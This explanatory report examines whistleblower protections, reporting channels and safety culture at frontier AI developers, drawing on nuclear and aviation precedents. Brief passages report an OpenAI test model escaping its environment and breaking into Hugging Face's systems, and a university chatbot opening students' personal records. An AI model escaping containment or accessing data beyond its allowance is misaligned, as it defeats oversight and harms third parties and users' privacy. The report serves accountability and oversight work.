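Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It turned parts of these voluntary arrangements into legal duties for the largest developers. According to AIWI's summary, a company must give staff an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern during an investigation, and report on the channel's activity to its officers and directors every quarter. It must also tell staff about their rights and have a separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

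The quarterly reports under SB 53 should make it harder for executives to keep a recurring problem from the board. But the directors may be the only people outside management who see them, whereas at Millstone the outside overseer sent its quarterly reports to the regulator and the company at the same time. The researcher would learn from monthly updates that somebody was working on her concern, but her dispute was about a launch three days away.

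AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy met the law's basic requirements for anonymity, protection from retaliation and outside reporting. But the policy left out the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, the notice of employees' rights and the separate process for senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, but employees still need to know about them, because someone deciding whether to report a senior executive needs to know that the executive will not receive the report.

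SB 53 protects only staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks. OpenAI does not appear to limit its anonymous channel to these staff, and AIWI recommends that other companies follow OpenAI's example. The law also sets a high threshold for reports about dangers, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Employees who report noncompliance are better protected. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that skips a promised test may be breaking the law in California. An older state law protects employees who report any legal violation to the government or inside their company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Together, the laws should protect many of the people whom SB 53's own definition leaves out. They would not protect someone whose concern is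 that the framework itself is too weak.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who warn the government or their own company about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and would bar enforcement of contracts that waive these rights. Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill would place no positive duties on companies. So it would protect someone who used an internal channel, but would not require a company to build one or answer the report.

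In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency. The bill might change that. The employee might also have been liable for revealing trade secrets, because federal law gives people immunity for disclosing them in confidence to the government only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

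Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats the defence bill as essential, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, also includes whistleblower protections. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

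The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, after criticising the whistleblower provisions of an earlier bill in the state.

### Europe and the White House accord

The EU's whistleblower directive gives staff a limited right to go public, which US law mostly does not. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU countries, a disclosure to the media or a campaign group may be protected if the company or an authority failed to act on an earlier report in time. It may also be protected if the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that evidence might be destroyed. This comes close to the fourth request in the Right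 to Warn letter, but the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so the person still has to connect the danger to such a breach.

The EU's AI Act has its own provisions for whistleblowers, and in November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting AI companies. An employee in Europe can therefore take a concern about a model directly to the authorities.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set control standards and begin board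 reviews in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

None of these measures necessarily gives staff a way to report anything, and it is unclear whether the January standards will require one. The auditors could still help by interviewing staff and reading the files on their concerns, as Millstone's overseer did, if the auditors' contracts let them talk to people in confidence. Auditors who examine only test results will learn little about whether the people running the tests feel able to object.

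### What outsiders know about trust

In December 2025, no AI company was publishing regular figures on the use and outcomes of its reporting channels, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared some information about use informally, during a review of its framework with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also promised to monitor and review its channel, but AIWI did not yet know whether it would publish the results. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing figures on use and outcomes.

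Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports either company receives, how many are anonymous, how many prove justified or how many people suffer retaliation. Outsiders could judge whether Millstone's reforms were working from its figures for concerns and the share it substantiated. An AI company could publish the same totals without revealing trade secrets, although one with few reports would have to avoid identifying people.

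There is also little testimony from staff. When AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025, it published two anonymous statements from insiders. One insider knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The other expected subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels, rather than dismissal. AIWI also said that many of the employees it had interviewed did not know, understand or trust their channels, but it did not say how many it had interviewed. Two statements chosen by a campaigning organisation cannot show how common these fears are, and both date from before the current policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. The statements are still believable, because the expert panel that interviewed Boeing's staff heard similar worries.

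AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares the public documents of seven developers and finds wide differences in what staff can report, how well the company protects them and how independent the reviewers are. Such a comparison can identify a badly designed policy, but staff may not trust even a well-written one.

AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. It points out that about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. The second figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is more dangerous, because if most people start internally, most victims of retaliation will have started there too. Seeing a lawyer first is still prudent,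 because an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has complained.

### The resignations of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

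Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but senior people at Anthropic soon replied to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment science), said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026).

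These replies are evidence that at least some Anthropic employees can criticise the company in public and keep their jobs. Few nuclear or aerospace managers in the earlier cases would have tolerated that. But Coxon objected to the company's whole strategy, and a channel for noncompliance reports could not have settled that objection, because Anthropic can follow its framework perfectly and still be moving too fast. The chief executive's agreement did not change the decision either.

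David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and repairs its safeguards afterwards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

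Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew what went into the reports OpenAI publishes to show a launch is safe. But he was one employee out of thousands, and his complaint was mainly about how fast the company works. Resignations like his and Coxon's are poor evidence about the hotlines, because people also leave over decisions a hotline was never meant to change.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

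Two disputes over dismissals bear more directly on whether employees can safely speak up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but does not by itself prove retaliation, and outsiders have no official finding to rely on.

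Around the beginning of October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

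OpenAI had warned staff about this in its policy, which lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it links to national security. The federal bill would probably not have helped the three, because it protects reports made to the government or inside the company, but not to watchdog groups. The proposals in the Right to Warn letter would have protected public disclosures, but only after other processes had failed. By that standard, whether the researchers would have been protected depends largely on what they shared and whom they had told first.

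OpenAI may have been entitled to dismiss three people who criticised its approach to safety, but colleagues with their own doubts can see that they lost their jobs. Explaining the decision to the workforce, as the nuclear regulator advises in such cases, might reassure those colleagues.

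## The dispute over whether these precedents fit AI developers

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety lead, wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He said releases of new models should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Others doubt that a software company can learn much from reactors and aircraft. Whether the precedents fit depends on which part of the older industries' systems an AI company would copy.

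### The argument from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case that AI developers resemble the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They look for four conditions that let an organisation drift towards an accident:

| Condition | Example from the disasters | What they see at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Companies and countries race, so whoever wants a delay has to justify it |
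| False assurance from success | Shuttle flights that survived seal damage | A model that passes its tests and causes no visible harm sets the standard for the next one |
| Structural secrecy | Plant operators' unreported workarounds | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work from different information |
| Weakened outside oversight | Boeing staff who certified aircraft for the FAA | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

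They argue that AI companies are in a worse position than their predecessors. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI companies are little more than a decade old and show all four conditions at once.

Nobody in this account has to be dishonest or break a rule, so Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone would help much. They want safety staff to have the power to halt a release and to report to someone who is not under pressure to release the product. They also want written objections that managers would have to answer and pass outside their own chain of command.

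### The overruled objections that nobody studies

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigations on that scale usually follow disasters. A study that starts from disasters can't be used to work out how often managers are wrong to overrule their engineers. If managers overruled 100 serious objections and only five turned out to be right, the study would include some of those five and none of the others. It would look much the same if 95 had been right. On the morning of the Challenger launch, NASA also went ahead despite Rockwell's worries about ice, and the ice did no harm.

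They also cite Sedlar and three colleagues, whose review of 33 studies found the same drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that the drift is common and therefore a poor predictor of catastrophe, since most organisations in those industries never have one.

Research on whistleblowers has a similar gap. Beri and Baker acknowledge that all 30 of their cases involved people whose reports succeeded. To compensate, they recorded what they could find about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing but kept quiet.

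How much the gap matters depends on the remedy. Answering objections in writing takes little work even if most are mistaken, especially where formal dissents are as rare as they are at the NRC. A power to halt releases would be much more disruptive, because each mistaken objection could delay a harmless product. The closest available measure of how often objections are right is the share of reactor concerns that the NRC substantiates, but few of those concerns resemble an engineer's argument with a manager over test data.

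### What critics of nuclear analogies object to

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four groups, which cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. The last group covers incident reporting and safety culture, and Hatz describes it as fairly new and quite optimistic.

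Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is a single kind of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and private companies do much of the work on AI. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it is developing quickly and unpredictably.

Some of these differences matter little for a reporting channel. A treaty inspector may struggle to find hidden software, but an employee already works on it. Private ownership is hardly a difference, since private companies ran Millstone and built the 737 MAX. The speed of development and disagreement about the dangers are problems for a reporting channel too.

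Hatz defends the analogy partly by arguing that it is useful even when it fails, because we learn something from finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but a company designing a hotline still needs to know which features to copy.

### No regulator that can close the site

The Millstone order worked because the NRC could keep the reactors shut. No US agency has that kind of licensing power over AI developers. The accord the developers signed at the White House in September 2026 keeps them self-regulated, under commitments that are only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

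The government does have some leverage over AI developers. The policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. A company that fears a blocked release has a reason to take staff warnings seriously. But without knowing the criteria, an employee can't tell whether a skipped test would matter to officials.

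Another reply is that the nuclear industry also regulated itself. After Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does". Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, sees this self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies. He calls them hostages of one another, because a company that moves recklessly pushes the others to follow. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* argues from both aviation and nuclear power that voluntary safety bodies can be useful.

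INPO's record supports this only in part. It had existed for more than 20 years when workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor. It also works alongside a regulator that can close plants. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO membership is voluntary, and several nuclear startups are now balking at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of an E&E News story. Competition is a further obstacle, because AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 sold power in their own territories and gained little from a neighbour's delay.

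An article on the legal site Lawfare proposes a body with legal backing, like the one US stockbrokers use to regulate themselves under government supervision. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management. The forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight, which Congress would have to provide.

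Confidential incident reporting depends less on a powerful regulator, because NASA runs ASRS without the power to ground anyone. But pilots report partly because the FAA waives its penalties. AI researchers have no licence to lose and would fear penalties from their employer instead, so any promise of immunity has to bind the employer.

### Defects and rules that companies define themselves

An inspector at a nuclear plant can check a valve against its specification, but language models have no comparable specification. Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal.

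*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes counting an event as an incident if it weakens a claim in an AI system's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. If a model helps a novice design and spread malware, for example, this weakens the claim that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if the safety case never mentions malware. The proposal draws on the NRC's rule that plants must report events that could have disabled a backup safety system, even if nobody needed the backup. In 2024 Millstone's present owner notified the agency that a secondary containment, an outer barrier against leaks, had not worked for eight hours.

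This is a good answer, though a company that makes only vague claims will have fewer incidents to report. People in the older industries also agreed less about what counted as a defect than the objection implies. Boeing employees disagreed about whether MCAS's repeated activation was a safety issue, and NASA kept accepting damage to seals that were never supposed to touch hot gas.

A developer can also rewrite its own rules. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws a warning from Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and risk staff responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. California now requires the largest AI developers to follow their published frameworks, but they can still revise a framework before it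 becomes inconvenient. A reporting channel should therefore accept objections to a proposed revision, and the company should answer them before the change takes effect.

### Small teams with valuable shares

Only a few people in a company of thousands may know about a particular test. Research on whistleblowers mostly concerns much larger organisations. The median employer in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 staff. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, though Beri and Baker think this figure is low because they drew on famous cases.

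Several developers could help protect the anonymity of employees who report concerns by sharing a channel that removes the company's name from each report, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does. A researcher is harder to identify among the staff of five companies than in a team of four. Technical details could still reveal who she is, so someone would have to edit the reports carefully before passing them on.

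AI researchers also rarely have a union. In aviation, a union can pull its members out of a reporting program if the airline punishes people who use it. AI staff can act together without a union. August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of top AI companies asked the US government in the summer of 2026 to build a mechanism for a possible pause in development. But a petition does not give them a representative who can read reports and object to a colleague's punishment.

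Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet, especially if the company can take the shares back, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreements. But they also give employees a reason to want the company to avoid a disaster. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that US financial regulators pay. Money was part of the motive in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. A reward would make little difference to someone with millions in shares unless the penalty was very large. Forbidding companies to take back shares that employees have earned would be simpler.

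### Secrecy and speed

AI companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A public report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals do so. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes whistleblower protection as only a partial solution to the secrecy of commercial software.

But secrecy limits who can receive a report more than it limits reporting itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, with only part of the team seeing it. A similar arrangement could work for staff reports. An approved outside body with technical expertise might have given the three researchers OpenAI dismissed a permitted place to take their concerns.

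The speed of AI development is a harder problem, because a company may release several models in the time the NRC takes to investigate one claim of retaliation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose monitoring fast-changing systems continuously and reserving periodic, deeper assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Periodic assessments make sense for speak-up channels, because employees who fear their managers will probably still fear them after the next release.

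Some problems also develop slowly enough for a quick procedure to address. According to August, OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. A procedure as fast as the NRC's new one for formal dissents might have prevented the break-in, but only if the signs appeared early enough.

### Borrowing one device at a time

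Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, blame-free incident reporting system modelled on ASRS. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate reporting from liability in the EU's rules for AI and set up independent investigators. It adds that the companies, the regulator and the investigators need to be separate bodies, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

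August, who audits AI systems, describes an incident that such a system could catch. A university hired her to examine a chatbot that answered general questions from students, and she discovered that it had been opening their personal records. The engineers fixed the problem as an ordinary bug and did not officially record it because no rule required them to. She proposes requiring companies to report incidents by a legal deadline and to let independent auditors into their testing environments.

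A legal duty to report every incident gives managers a reason to discourage staff from finding incidents, a problem ASRS avoids. Aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with voluntary reports of mistakes, and the AI industry could do the same.

It is less clear who would run the voluntary part. In aviation, NASA had technical expertise and no power over pilots. The US government's AI testing centre has the expertise, but its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An AI researcher might reasonably wonder who would see her report, as pilots did when the FAA ran its own program in 1975. The Frontier Model Forum is outside government, but its members are the employers whose staff would be filing the reports.

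Outside audits could cover safety culture too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read governance records and examine how a company makes safety decisions. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, rules similar to the NRC's conditions for Millstone's overseer. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal, but the need for such audits is clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of 12 developers, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. Commitments on speaking up varied widely, with Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, arguably making the strongest. Those scores cover only what the companies have written down, so somebody would have to ask staff in confidence to learn whether they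 believe it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against expecting too much of practices borrowed from other industries, since a company cannot create a safety culture just by adopting them. In experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. More usefully, the paper suggests that an organisation agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, instead of arguing about each one afresh. For example, an AI company could decide months ahead not to release a model until its cyber-risk testing is finished. A researcher who reported an unfinished test three days before launch would then not have to persuade anyone to delay the release.

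### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes turn on facts that nobody has yet collected:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How often are managers right to overrule a dissent? | A random sample of NASA's recorded dissents, checked against what happened later |
| Do developers loosen their safety rules because of competition? | Every revision of their published frameworks, compared with rivals' launches and new safety findings |
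| Do small teams and valuable shares keep staff quiet? | Confidential surveys at several developers, broken down by team size and shareholding |
| Is there time to investigate before a release? | The dates when staff first noticed a problem, reported it and got an answer |

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing companies' rule revisions to distinguish drift from honest learning, but admit that the changes so far are consistent with either. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new safety findings, while one that is drifting would relax them after competitors' moves. The test is sensible but will be hard to apply, because developers release models so often that almost any revision will follow a rival's launch. Researchers would also need records of the internal objections to each change and the company's answers, which a written dissent process would produce.

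Other disagreements are about values. People who accept the same figures can still disagree about how many needless delays they would tolerate to avoid one disaster. They also disagree about which disasters to worry about. Barkett and colleagues fear an AI failure from which nobody could recover, while *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects talk of hypothetical future catastrophes as a distraction from the harm existing systems do. Both papers use Challenger to argue that engineers who object need real influence over the decision.
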